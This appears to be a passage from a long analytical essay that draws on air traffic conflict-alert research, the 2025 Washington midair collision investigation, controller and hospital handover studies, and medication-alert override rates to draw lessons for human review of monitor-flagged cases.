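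Allendoerfer and colleagues called nuisance alerts the most serious human factors problem with the alert systems. They argued that so many useless alerts desensitize controllers, and that this may have contributed to the accidents. But their evidence for desensitization came from other fields. In one hospital study, anesthetists responded to only 3.4% of operating-room alarms. The FAA recordings show how often alerts were useless, but not whether useless alerts made controllers worse at answering real ones.

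They also cited research in which people did better without an automated aid if it was right less than 70% of the time. It seems too strong to conclude from this that controllers might do better to ignore conflict alerts altogether. A later analysis put the threshold at 67%, but Ruskin and colleagues report that it came with a caution that no single threshold could be set for every kind of work. A controller who already looks for conflicts can also use the alert as a second check, though it causes some distraction.

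Wickens and colleagues used radar tracks from five facilities to test directly for the cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts teach controllers to ignore the system. The journal version of their study covers 495 alerts, of which about 45% were false (the conference version has 497 and 47%). Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation.

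The two studies' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. The 45% covers alerts for conflicts that weren't real, while the 81–87% also includes alerts for real conflicts that controllers were already handling. The alarm that Wickens and colleagues studied had a precision of about 55%, far above the 0.9% in the million-action example, but controllers could still have learned very little from it. Allendoerfer and colleagues mainly measured how useful the monitor was. The radar tracks are better evidence of how controllers respond to true alerts.

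These results are not conclusive, though. The study compared only five facilities. If each counts as a single data point, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Facilities also differ in traffic and staffing, and one with many false alerts might have more experienced controllers, which would hide some of the harm from those alerts.

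### Do controllers already have the picture?

In the review *ATC Signaling Systems*, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020) attribute the result of the radar-track study, which Stephen Rice also worked on, to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the traffic. In their view, controllers keep a mental picture of where the aircraft are going and don't wait for an alert before looking for conflicts. They also repeat a suggestion that false alerts may sometimes improve controllers' awareness, but this is still only a hypothesis.

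The 67% of aircraft that got an early response fit this explanation well. The delays are harder to interpret. When controllers first responded after a conflict alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for an advisory and 88 seconds for an instruction. They are very unlikely to have spent that long looking for the aircraft, because in the experiment by Kearney and colleagues, controllers with no previous view of the traffic took about five seconds to find the conflicting pair among 18 aircraft.

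The delays also suggest that few of these alerts were urgent. With a look-ahead time of 75 seconds and accurate projections, more than half of the instructions would have come after the aircraft lost separation, but the FAA recorded no errors. Allendoerfer and colleagues infer that controllers usually waited to see how a situation developed. That is probably right, although a controller who overlooked the alert for a minute and then noticed the conflict would respond just as late.

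Very few controllers' responses followed the sequence the alert's designers intended, which was to hear of a conflict and immediately move an aircraft. Controllers first responded with an instruction clearly aimed at the conflict for only three aircraft, after a median delay of four seconds. The alert may have worked as intended in those cases, but the delay is so short that the controllers may already have been watching the aircraft.

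Some of the controllers' foresight may also come from other software. En route controllers now have a conflict probe, which can warn of a possible conflict up to 20 minutes ahead. A controller who acts before the conflict alert may therefore be responding to this earlier, less urgent warning. That would still explain why the later alert seldom matters, but unaided human judgment would deserve less of the credit.

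If controllers do act early on most conflicts, only a few true alerts reach a controller who is unaware of the danger. Those alerts are the most likely to prevent a collision, and a cry-wolf effect confined to them would barely change the averages in either study. Accident investigations, including the one into the 2025 midair collision near Washington, can show how alerts fail in such cases, but they don't count the times an alert helped a controller catch a missed conflict in time. Researchers still need a detection rate for controllers who didn't already know about the conflict, such as those who have just taken over a sector. They can't calculate it from radio recordings or radar tracks alone, because neither records what the controller knew.

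### An alert that names the hazard

The design of an alert can help a controller who has lost track of the traffic recover quickly. The system that Kearney and colleagues studied, which Ireland shares with four other European countries, used the same four beeps for three hazards: a conflict between aircraft, an aircraft too close to the ground, and an aircraft about to enter restricted airspace. The researchers replaced the middle two beeps with a synthetic voice that said "conflict", "altitude" or "airspace".

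They tested both versions on 77 qualified Irish controllers, 38 with the beeps and 39 with the voice. Each controller saw a radar screenshot for each hazard, heard the alert and marked the aircraft responsible.

| Hazard | Average response time with beeps | Average response time with the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between aircraft | 5.18 seconds | 2.56 seconds |
| Low altitude | 3.71 seconds | 2.78 seconds |
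| Restricted airspace | 3.09 seconds | 2.68 seconds |

Conflicts showed the largest gain, perhaps because the screen already labeled the other two hazards but not this one. A controller also has to work out how two aircraft relate, while the other hazards involve only one. Controllers with more than ten years' experience were no faster than their colleagues. Their times for conflicts also varied more with beeps (standard deviation 3.67 seconds) than with the voice (0.70 seconds). The voice may therefore have helped partly by preventing a few very slow responses.

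The result is hard to apply to a control room because the participants responded to screenshots. They had no moving traffic to manage, knew an alert was coming and never had to decide whether it was false. The experimenters recorded times only for correct responses, so the average times don't show whether the voice reduced mistakes. Marking the aircraft is only the first step in separating them. The researchers add that the order of the scenarios may have affected the differences between hazards.

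The system gives a 90-second warning of a conflict, so saving 2.6 seconds adds about 3% to the time available. That could matter when an aircraft turns unexpectedly and the alert comes late. It would help much less when a controller has already seen the conflict and is waiting to see whether it resolves itself.

More noticeable alerts can also backfire if most of them are useless. Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that a louder alert would only irritate controllers unless the FAA also reduced nuisance alerts. At one American facility, investigators found that somebody had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. A spoken alert gives more information than a beep, but controllers might also muffle a voice that keeps announcing conflicts they have already dealt with.

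### When almost every alert is false

The West African alarm that was false on 313 of 315 occasions is a more extreme case. Its precision was 0.6%, close to that of the monitor in the million-action example. Most of its errors were unrelated to look-ahead time. According to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, 229 alerts involved a single aircraft that the system treated as two in the same place, because it had failed to merge the aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft broadcast. Another 29 came from pairs of false positions where there was no aircraft.

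Each of the remaining 55 false alerts involved two aircraft that were safely separated. The paper attributes these alerts largely to the controllers, who sometimes closed an aircraft's flight record just before it left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload. This could set off an alert when another aircraft was entering nearby, even with the required 1,000 feet between them.

The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts made them less aware of the traffic. Seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many, while the other 19 said they analyzed an alert before acknowledging it.

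Those seven answers are the clearest sign of cry-wolf behavior in these studies of controllers. They don't show that false alerts caused anyone to miss a true one, because the survey covered only false alerts. No incidents followed. Most of the false alerts were also easy to recognize, because they involved a single aircraft shown with two labels. A controller who dismisses those on sight might still take an alert about two separate aircraft seriously.

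The West African system also produced far fewer conflict alerts, about one a day, while the five American en route centers averaged 220 an hour each during the busy periods that Allendoerfer and colleagues sampled. Precision alone is therefore a poor guide to how much an alarm disrupts people's work. A controller has time to investigate one alert a day even if it is almost certainly false, but hundreds an hour across a center take up much more attention, even if each check is brief.

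More recent American evidence comes from Ruskin and colleagues, who found 370 relevant reports from 2015 to 2020 in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and also interviewed former controllers. Reporting is voluntary, so the reports can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The researchers say some alerts are redundant because controllers can't tell the system that they have seen a conflict and dealt with it, so the software can't silence the alert while it keeps monitoring the aircraft.

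Allendoerfer and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2007, modeled on the snooze button of an alarm clock. A controller would silence an alert, and it would return if the conflict lasted too long or became more urgent. Controllers could already suppress alerts by hand, but many alerts ended so soon that it was easier to wait, and a controller who had silenced an alert before an error could expect to be blamed.

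## The 2025 Washington midair collision

At about 8:48 p.m. on January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on board died. A conflict alert had activated in the control tower 26 seconds before the collision, and the controller responded to it after about six seconds. The accident is a well-documented case in which a controller who didn't expect a conflict received a true alert.

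The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reconstructs the collision from radar, radio recordings and both aircraft's flight recorders. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the Board's full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

### How the two aircraft came together

The jet, American Airlines flight 5342, was approaching from the south to land on runway 1. About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked its crew to use runway 33 instead, which would leave room for airplanes waiting to take off from runway 1. The crew agreed. The new approach crossed the river from the southeast and passed over Route 4, a published helicopter route along the east bank.

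Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was 6.5 nautical miles away. The crew consisted of a pilot taking her annual evaluation, an instructor and a crew chief. The instructor answered almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes a pilot responsible for keeping clear of another aircraft by eye. The controller approved. He would otherwise have had to keep the aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically, but visual separation has no minimum distance.

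The Board concluded that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong airplane. Five were approaching in the dark, and from the helicopter they would have looked like a tight cluster of lights near the horizon. The controller had said that the jet was "circling" to runway 33, but the helicopter crew did not hear that word because radio reception was poor. Only 5–7% of northbound arrivals had landed on runway 33 in the previous year, so the instructor probably expected the jet on his right, heading for runway 1, but it approached from his left.

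The controller didn't expect a conflict either. He thought the jet would land before the helicopter reached its path. He meant to tell the jet's crew about the helicopter, but he turned to other traffic and never did.

### The last 26 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 | The conflict alert activates, with the aircraft 1.6 miles apart. The controller is in the middle of an exchange with a medical helicopter. |
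| 20 | He asks the Army crew whether they have the "C-R-J" (the jet's model) in sight. The alert is audible behind his voice. |
| 19 | The jet's own collision-avoidance system announces "Traffic, traffic". |
| 17 | He tells the Army crew to pass behind the jet. A button press in the helicopter blocks most of the instruction. |
| 15 | The instructor says he has an aircraft in sight and requests visual separation again. The controller approves. |
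| 7 | The conflict alert stops. |
| 6 | The instructor tells the pilot to come left, guessing that this is why the controller asked. |
| 5 | Another airplane calls the controller, who is still dealing with it when the aircraft collide. |
| 1 | The jet's crew pull up sharply. |
| 0 | The conflict alert activates again as the aircraft collide. |

The alert consisted of a tone, a flashing "CA" beside both aircraft on the radar display, and an entry in a list of conflicts. It is unclear how much the alert prompted the controller's question. He recalled noticing the conflict during his normal scan, but also said that after the alert he saw the helicopter was "way closer" to the jet than it should have been.

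The blocked instruction was the only one that could have separated the aircraft. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which cut out the words "two five pass behind that". The controller's equipment couldn't warn him of this. The instructor's reply suggested the words had been lost, since it didn't mention passing behind anything, but the controller answered only "vis separation".

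The jet's crew had little reason to act. Helicopters used a separate radio frequency, so the crew could hear the controller but not the helicopter's replies. If they were listening, the controller's transmissions would have suggested that the helicopter could see them and would keep clear. They were trained to look for traffic after a "Traffic, traffic" warning but not to maneuver because of the warning alone. The warning system could also issue instructions to climb or descend, but not below 900 feet.

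### Why the controller asked a question

FAA rules require a controller to issue a safety alert when they believe two aircraft are dangerously close. The controller tells the pilot where the other aircraft is and, if feasible, gives an instruction such as a turn or climb, ending with the word "immediately". The Washington controller gave neither crew a safety alert. Homendy said he should have alerted both and told them how to avoid each other.

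The Board explained that asking a question took the controller less mental effort than issuing a safety alert. To issue an alert, he would have had to work out where each aircraft was from the other's point of view and choose a maneuver. In the last two minutes before the collision, he spent 60% of his time speaking or listening on the radio. He was handling 12 aircraft, including five helicopters, and had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier, when he was handling ten.

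Part of this workload was avoidable. The controller was handling both local control for airplanes and helicopter control, which under the tower's procedures should normally be separate until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays. The tower had kept them combined since 3:40 that afternoon, although it had enough staff to separate them. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026) describes how the rule weakened from requiring in 2016 that the helicopter position "must be open" to stating by 2024 only that it "should normally" be separate. The supervisor told investigators that the tower had been handling one helicopter at a time, which the radar and radio records contradict. The Board thought a separate helicopter controller might have given the crew an earlier and more useful warning.

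Expectation probably mattered as much as workload. Wilson (2026) points out in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that visual separation had worked repeatedly, which made a failure harder to notice. Radar data from January 2018 to February 2025 show 348 occasions when helicopters on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 came within 500 feet of an airplane. None of the earlier encounters ended in a collision, so they could easily have seemed like successes.

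Klein's recognition-primed account, which Homendy's analysis uses to explain how controllers decide quickly, also helps explain this mistake. A controller at the airport soon learned whether two aircraft had stayed apart, but rarely learned whether the pilots had seen each other. An Army instructor admitted to investigators that he had sometimes requested visual separation before he had found the traffic, because he knew it was far away and he might otherwise have to hold. If pilots give the same answer whether or not they have seen the airplane, a controller can't tell a safe case from a dangerous one by asking them. Experience could therefore make controllers more confident in visual separation without making them better at noticing when it was failing.

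By asking the question, the controller passed the decision to a crew who knew less than he did. He had both aircraft on his radar display and knew which runway the jet was using. The instructor was trying to pick out the jet's lights among others and was probably looking in the wrong part of the sky.

### Did the alert itself contribute?

The tower's software uses three methods to detect conflicts, based on straight-line paths, maneuvers and current proximity. The alert looks and sounds the same whichever method triggers it, so the controller has to judge how serious the conflict is. At Reagan National, the alert activated five times in the 18 minutes before the collision, and controllers said it often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths or continued after they had dealt with a conflict.

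There is little sign that a cry-wolf effect slowed this controller, although Wilson lists desensitization as a concern and Homendy's analysis cites the high nuisance-alert rates that Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated. He spoke about six seconds after the alert activated, and he spent part of that time waiting for the medical helicopter to reply. Controllers in the Irish experiment, who had nothing else to do, were only about a second faster. In another study that Homendy cites, expert tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds.

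Frequent alerts may instead have led him to take this one less seriously. Asking a question would have been a reasonable response to most of the alerts he heard, and nothing in this alert distinguished the conflict from the others. But his workload and his trust in visual separation would explain the question equally well.

The other two people responsible for watching the traffic didn't intervene. The assistant controller heard the alert while she was writing down what the helicopters were doing, a task the Board thought should have waited. The supervisor didn't remember the alert. He had been supervising for more than two hours without a required break, which the Board concluded had probably made him less alert.

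### Was there enough time?

The FAA estimates that a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to see an approaching aircraft, recognize the danger, decide how to avoid it, move the controls and wait for their own aircraft to respond. The alert activated 26 seconds before the collision, which left the controller 13.5 seconds to understand the conflict and finish speaking.

The controller began his question 20 seconds before the collision. If he had instead given that crew a five-second safety alert, they would have had 15 seconds to respond, 2.5 more than the FAA estimates a crew needs. A second five-second alert, to the other crew, would have left that crew only ten seconds. It would therefore have mattered which crew he called first, and he had almost no time to decide.

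Allendoerfer and colleagues' minimum of 20 seconds for a useful response is less encouraging, since it would have taken all the time the controller had. But that minimum includes time for an ordinary radio exchange, and a pilot who hears "immediately" may act before replying. A crew ordered to turn or climb also would not have to look for the other aircraft first, and the FAA's 12.5 seconds includes time for that search.

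Simulations by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory suggest that even a late maneuver could have helped. The researchers assumed that the jet's collision-avoidance system could order a climb or descent at altitudes as low as 300 feet, and that pilots responded after five seconds. This reduced the risk of a near collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) by more than 65%, even though the order would presumably have come after the warning that sounded 19 seconds before impact. Pilots practice obeying these orders, so a controller's spoken instruction might have been less effective.

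The Board found that after a standard safety alert, either crew "could have taken immediate action" to avoid the collision, and Soper says only that an alert "may have allowed" this. The Board did not claim that a better response would certainly have prevented the accident. A prompt alert would probably have improved the odds considerably, but it would have had to reach a crew over the same unreliable radio link.

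The wording of the controller's instruction would have mattered too. If the helicopter crew had heard "pass behind that C-R-J", they would still have needed to know which airplane the controller meant. An order to turn to a particular heading would have worked even if the instructor was looking at the wrong airplane.

### What the Board blamed first

In its statement of probable cause, the Board first blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failing to review routes and data regularly, and failing to act on recommendations to reduce the collision risk. The Board also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation to keep traffic moving.

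Other causes include the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet and the tower team's failure to issue safety alerts. The Board attributed the tower's errors to the workload of the combined positions and the lack of a process for assessing risk during a shift. It also faulted the Army for not making sure pilots understood how inaccurate their altimeters could be. The Board listed the limits of the warning systems on the two aircraft as a contributing factor, but did not list the tower's conflict alert among the causes.

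This order seems right because the route left little room for error. The maximum altitude on that part of Route 4 was 200 feet, and the helicopter was at about 278 feet when it hit the jet. The crew probably thought they were below the limit, because their altimeter likely read about 100 feet too low. But even a helicopter flying at exactly 200 feet over the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33.

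The FAA had also received warnings. After a helicopter and an airplane nearly collided at the same place in 2013, tower staff formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing Route 4. Soper reports that the FAA chose not to act on the proposal. It also rejected a suggestion to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. In 2023, the facility that feeds airplanes to the airport asked to reduce the maximum from 36 to 32 arrivals an hour when landings were to the north in good weather. According to the tower's operations manager, district management called the request "too political".

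### Recommendations and changes

Two of the Board's 50 recommendations concern the tower's conflict alerts. The Board recommended that the FAA make the alerts reflect the severity of each conflict, and then train controllers to use the new version. An FAA manager said at the Board's hearing that software improvements already available could give each of the three detection methods its own color or sound. That would help only if the detection method indicates how urgent the conflict is.

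The Board expects severity cues to speed reactions to the most critical alerts. In this accident, faster recognition could have saved only a few seconds, and a clearer signal might have helped more by prompting an order instead of a question. Other recommendations more directly address the choice between an order and a question. The Board wants annual scenario-based training in handling threats and errors, and recurrent training on the limits of visual separation. It also asked for equipment that warns when one radio transmission blocks another, and for limits on how long supervisors work without relief.

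Some proposed changes would give pilots more time. If the jet had carried equipment that received position broadcasts from other aircraft, its crew could have had a first warning 59 seconds before impact, 33 seconds earlier than the tower's alert. The Army crew had tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before impact, but their helmets couldn't receive the sound. The Board wants pilots to be able to hear such warnings wherever aircraft must broadcast their positions. At the hearing, an FAA official supported requiring the receiving equipment, although the agency had declined in November 2024 to add such requirements.

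The FAA's early changes mostly reduced the chance of such a conflict. The agency restricted helicopter flights near the airport immediately after the accident, and in March 2025 it removed the section of Route 4 where the aircraft collided. It also barred the use of runway 33 during certain helicopter operations and cut the maximum arrival rate to 30 an hour. In January 2026, the FAA told the Board that it had analyzed helicopter operations around the airport and made further changes to the route chart. The Board had not received that analysis when it completed its report, and it asked for a formal safety review of the remaining routes.

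## Taking over a situation already in progress

The controller in Washington had been handling both aircraft before the conflict alert activated, but someone reviewing an escalated case often has only a flag, a short summary and a countdown. The harm from missing the earlier context is hard to measure directly, because nobody knows how the same reviewer would have decided after following the case from the start. Handovers between colleagues offer the closest evidence, since they happen at a recorded time and researchers can count the errors that follow.

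Shift handovers are probably easier than taking over when an automated monitor escalates, though, because the person taking over a shift can usually watch for a while first and ask questions of someone who knows the situation.

### How one controller relieves another

*En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) describes four steps by which one American air traffic controller relieves another. First, the incoming controller previews the position by reading the latest notices, studying the radar display and watching the outgoing controller work. The outgoing controller then gives a spoken briefing, which the facility records. Next, the incoming controller takes responsibility for the traffic. Finally, the outgoing controller stays, usually for less than 30 seconds, to check that the sector is still safe.

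A briefing checklist covers things the display may not make obvious, such as aircraft that have permission to depart but haven't taken off, and agreements with neighboring controllers. If two aircraft later get too close, investigators play back the recording to check whether the briefing was complete, but the recording doesn't show what the incoming controller understood.

### Are the first minutes more dangerous?

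Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues reviewed 154 documents spanning 45 years for *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (2006) and found that a relatively high share of separation errors came early in an air traffic controller's time on position. Bailey and colleagues saw the same pattern in 1,965 errors at en route centers between June 2001 and June 2004, with more errors in the first ten minutes than in any other ten-minute interval. The research organization MITRE had earlier found 15–18% of errors in each of the first three intervals.

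The FAA responded by trying to improve the briefings. But the error counts did not account for how many controllers were still on position at each minute. A controller who leaves after fifteen minutes works the early intervals but never reaches the third, so the early intervals would have the most errors even if the risk never changed.

Labor agreements had prevented the FAA from releasing records of normal shifts, even to researchers. Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, obtained 1,397,206 of them, covering six centers in 2006, and compared them with 290 errors. The table shows the first 80 minutes, when all but 19 of the errors occurred.

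| Minutes on position | Errors | Controllers on position at the start | Errors per 100,000 controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 52 | 1,397,206 | 3.7 |
| 10–20 | 43 | 1,263,945 | 3.4 |
| 20–30 | 50 | 1,158,270 | 4.3 |
| 30–40 | 36 | 1,035,214 | 3.5 |
| 40–50 | 25 | 874,583 | 2.9 |
| 50–60 | 24 | 681,312 | 3.5 |
| 60–70 | 26 | 510,628 | 5.1 |
| 70–80 | 15 | 372,515 | 4.0 |

If each controller counts once for every interval they began, the first interval has 17.6% of the exposure and 17.9% of the errors, so the early peak in errors is almost exactly what a constant risk would produce.

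Bailey still suggests that the transfer might explain 14 of the 52 early errors, because the risk falls between the first interval and the second. That estimate uses rates rounded to four and three per 100,000, and the unrounded rates give only four or five errors. The risk also rises again in the third interval, and Bailey has no explanation for this.

This doesn't show that taking over is harmless. With so few errors, the risk in the first ten minutes could plausibly be anywhere from 24% below the later average to 38% above it. The average over ten minutes could also obscure a brief rise in risk. If the risk doubled for two minutes and then returned to normal, the rate for the whole interval would rise by only 20%. Bailey and colleagues also say that controllers more often relieve each other when traffic is light enough to do so safely, so an average error rate at those times might mean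 that newcomers are doing worse than they should.

Those first two minutes matter much more in escalation review than in a control room. A controller who is slow to understand the traffic still has most of an hour to work once they do, but a reviewer with a four-minute deadline has to decide while still learning the case, and then starts again with an unfamiliar one.

### The predecessor's plan

Bailey and colleagues use a model from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, to describe how an incoming controller builds a mental picture of the traffic. The controller first recalls what the sector normally looks like and updates that memory with the latest notices. The controller then watches the display and the outgoing controller, which adds movement to the picture, and forms guesses about what is happening. The briefing can confirm or correct those guesses.

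The incoming controller then tries to work out the outgoing controller's plan, imagines it continuing, and looks for conflicts the briefing didn't mention. If there are any, the two controllers decide whether to resolve them before or after the transfer. The incoming controller then adopts or adapts the plan.

A controller who knows the sector well may look at the traffic, feel comfortable and take over without understanding what the predecessor was trying to do. If the predecessor meant to turn an aircraft in the next ten minutes, the newcomer can know the position of every aircraft and still not know about the turn. The predecessor stays to watch for less than 30 seconds and will probably have left before the omission causes trouble.

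Klein's fire commanders also relied on a sense of familiarity, but the cues they needed were in the fire, whereas a radar display may not show a colleague's intentions.

The model is an idealization, and there is little evidence for the shortcut. Investigators listed the relief briefing as a cause of 455 of the 1,965 errors, but Bailey and colleagues found an explanation of what went wrong with the briefing in only 37 cases. Just over half of these happened in the first ten minutes. For those errors, investigators cited the newcomer's failure to use information from the briefing nine times and an incomplete briefing five times. Bailey and colleagues also examined 24 of the errors in which the controller had misread or overlooked something on the radar display, and in 18 of them a controller had failed to project where the aircraft were going.

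Those numbers fit the model, since someone who skips the predecessor's plan should have the most trouble with what happens next. But investigators may also be more inclined to blame a briefing when an error follows it closely. The reports rarely show whether the controller forgot the information or never thought through what it meant, and a memory aid would help only with forgetting.

In an earlier study for NASA (1980), Ralph Grayson attributed more of the errors to the person giving the briefing. He analyzed 52 voluntary reports of faulty relief briefings and found that the outgoing controller had made the error in 36 cases and the incoming controller in nine. The difference may partly reflect the rules of the time, which made the outgoing controller responsible for the briefing. Grayson noticed that people who filed reports tended to treat that responsibility as total, even when the incoming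 controller could have checked the information.

In one report, a controller accidentally deleted an aircraft from the radar display and the computer. A minute later, he briefed his replacement on every aircraft that still had a label. The briefing matched the display, so neither controller had any reason to notice the missing aircraft. A summary that a monitor writes from its own records can fail in the same way, and a reviewer who checks it only against those records will find no discrepancy. Grayson recommended that newcomers check a briefing against all the available sources, including the flight-progress strips that controllers used to track each aircraft.

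The model also suggests that a reviewer who gets no history needs more than a description of the current state. Someone deciding whether to release a frozen payment might see the amount and the reason for the flag, but not that a colleague has asked the customer for documents and expects them within the hour. One line about what to expect next could help the reviewer more than several lines of history.

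### Handing over in a hurry

Incident reports mentioned the relief briefing in 74 of the cases that Bailey and colleagues examined. In 61 of these, one controller had replaced another or taken on a colleague's duties when positions or sectors were combined, and the reports described no outside time pressure. In the other 13, a colleague had joined to take over part of an overloaded controller's work. Time pressure was evident in these cases because traffic was rapidly exceeding what the controller could handle safely.

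The trouble typically began when the controller asked for help too late, or when a supervisor was slow to notice that the controller needed help or to provide it. By then, explaining the situation to a second person took attention away from managing it.

Only two of the 13 errors happened in the first ten minutes, compared with 27 of the 61 in the other group. The database measures time on position for the controller primarily responsible for the error, who may have been the overloaded one already at work, so the low count doesn't mean that rushed newcomers did well at first. The reports also can't show how much haste raises the risk, because no one knows how many rushed transfers went smoothly.

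Grayson's reports include five transfers with no briefing, most often because the outgoing controller was too busy to give one. In another kind of case, a supervisor unplugged a controller's headset and took over, saying he needed no briefing because he already knew the traffic. He may well have known it, but a formal briefing could still have told him something the display didn't show.

Grayson suggests that when traffic is heavy, the newcomer should watch until there is a chance for a proper briefing, or a third person should answer the radio during the briefing. A newcomer who has been watching can then take in a lot within a few seconds. A monitor could similarly warn a reviewer that a case is becoming doubtful before it needs a decision. The reviewer would then spend some time on cases that never needed one. But if the monitor waits until it is nearly certain, the reviewer comes in too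 late, like a colleague called by a controller who is already overloaded.

### When the computer names the wrong controller

Aircraft also pass from one controller to another when they cross into a new sector. The sending controller offers the aircraft through the computer, and the receiving controller clicks to accept it. The radar display then shows the receiving sector as the owner, but the pilot is still on the sending controller's frequency. The sending controller has to tell the pilot to change, and the pilot has to acknowledge, retune the radio and check in.

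Controllers often start the computer handoff several minutes before they tell the pilot to change frequency, according to Allendoerfer and colleagues. During that time, the controller shown on the display as responsible can't speak to the pilot. The opposite can happen near an airport, where an approach controller may send a pilot to the tower's frequency without making a computer entry.

If an alert activates during either mismatch, the label beside the aircraft does not reliably show who can act. A controller has to remember who has the aircraft, look at the flight strips or call a colleague. A call adds work for both controllers if the colleague is already dealing with the problem, and if nobody is, it takes time the first controller could have spent talking to the pilot. Each controller might also assume that the other is handling the problem.

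The National Transportation Safety Board's 2006 list of accidents includes three that happened within a few minutes of a handoff and involved some confusion about responsibility. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed a study of the link between handoffs and alerts, but they didn't measure how often alerts occur that close to a handoff. The three accidents are reason enough to pay attention to this confusion, but it may not have caused them.

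A review queue can assign a case to someone who can't stop it. A payment may have moved to another bank, or an account to another team, while the flag remains with the first reviewer. That reviewer first needs to know who can still intervene, because even a perfect summary of the case wouldn't enable them to stop it themselves.

### Structured handovers in hospitals

Doctors hand over patients at the end of each shift. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes the start of the night shift as particularly critical, because the doctor on duty takes charge of more patients, most of them unfamiliar, with less supervision from senior colleagues.

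I-PASS is a standard format for these handovers. The outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is (I), summarizes the case (P), lists what needs doing (A), and explains what might go wrong and how to respond (S). The incoming doctor then repeats the main points and asks questions (the final S). The format includes the predecessor's plan, which an incoming controller can skip, and lets the outgoing doctor hear whether the incoming doctor has understood it.

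Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, compared errors before and after nine hospitals in the United States and Canada introduced the I-PASS handoff program for doctors in training. The hospitals' pediatric programs had 36 to 182 trainees each. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm that better care could have avoided, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100.

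Harm that doctors couldn't have prevented barely changed, at 3.0 events per 100 admissions before the program and 2.8 after. This makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier. Spoken handovers took 2.4 minutes per patient before the program and 2.5 minutes after, and trainees spent about as much time with patients and at computers as before.

However, the drop in errors may have other explanations. As Soon's *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* points out, the study wasn't randomized and had no control group running at the same time, so the hospitals might have been improving anyway. Error rates fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The program also included training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep the new habits going. Any of these could have reduced errors, so a hospital that only hands out the mnemonic shouldn't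 expect a 23% drop.

Later studies give better evidence that people can learn the format than that it prevents harm. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handovers. Eight of the nine elements checked had improved after 18 months, but readmissions didn't change significantly. Readmission depends on much besides the handover, so this is weak evidence against a benefit. A 2026 audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, found improvement in every element of the format.

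Getting people to keep to the format is known to be difficult. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Most of the strongest evidence also comes from trainees, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* says it is not yet known how well more experienced doctors keep using the format.

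The case for giving reviewers a structured summary is therefore weaker than the 23% figure suggests. The P in I-PASS covers the events that led to admission and the patient's course in the hospital, so the incoming doctor gets a history. The doctors also talk to each other, whereas a reviewer reading a summary usually can't ask its author questions or discover a misunderstanding. A monitor could fill in every heading without providing a history or allowing that kind of conversation.

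Restoring spoken handovers would take more time than most queues allow. At 2.5 minutes each, handovers for the 10,089 flags in the million-action example would take 420 hours, while ten-second reviews would take 28. An organization could reserve handovers for the few cases in which the history might change the decision, but somebody would have to recognize those cases before hearing the history.

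## Clinicians responding to medication and sepsis alerts

Hospital software warns clinicians about prescriptions that look unsafe and patients who may be getting worse. A medication alert appears while a doctor is placing an order, usually for a patient the doctor has just been thinking about, and takes seconds to answer. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. A sepsis alert may concern a patient nobody is worried about, and a clinician usually has minutes or hours to work out whether the patient has sepsis.

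### How often prescribers override

Prescribing software checks each order against the patient's record. It may warn that the patient is allergic to the drug, that two drugs interact, or that the dose is wrong for someone with poor kidney function. The prescriber can change the order or override the alert, sometimes after picking a reason such as "will monitor" from a list.

Prescribers override most medication alerts, and the rate has hardly changed in twenty years. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006) reviewed 17 papers and found override rates of 49–96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found rates of 46–96% across 23 studies. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reported that prescribers at one teaching hospital overrode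 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions between 2019 and 2021. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that prescribers at another hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

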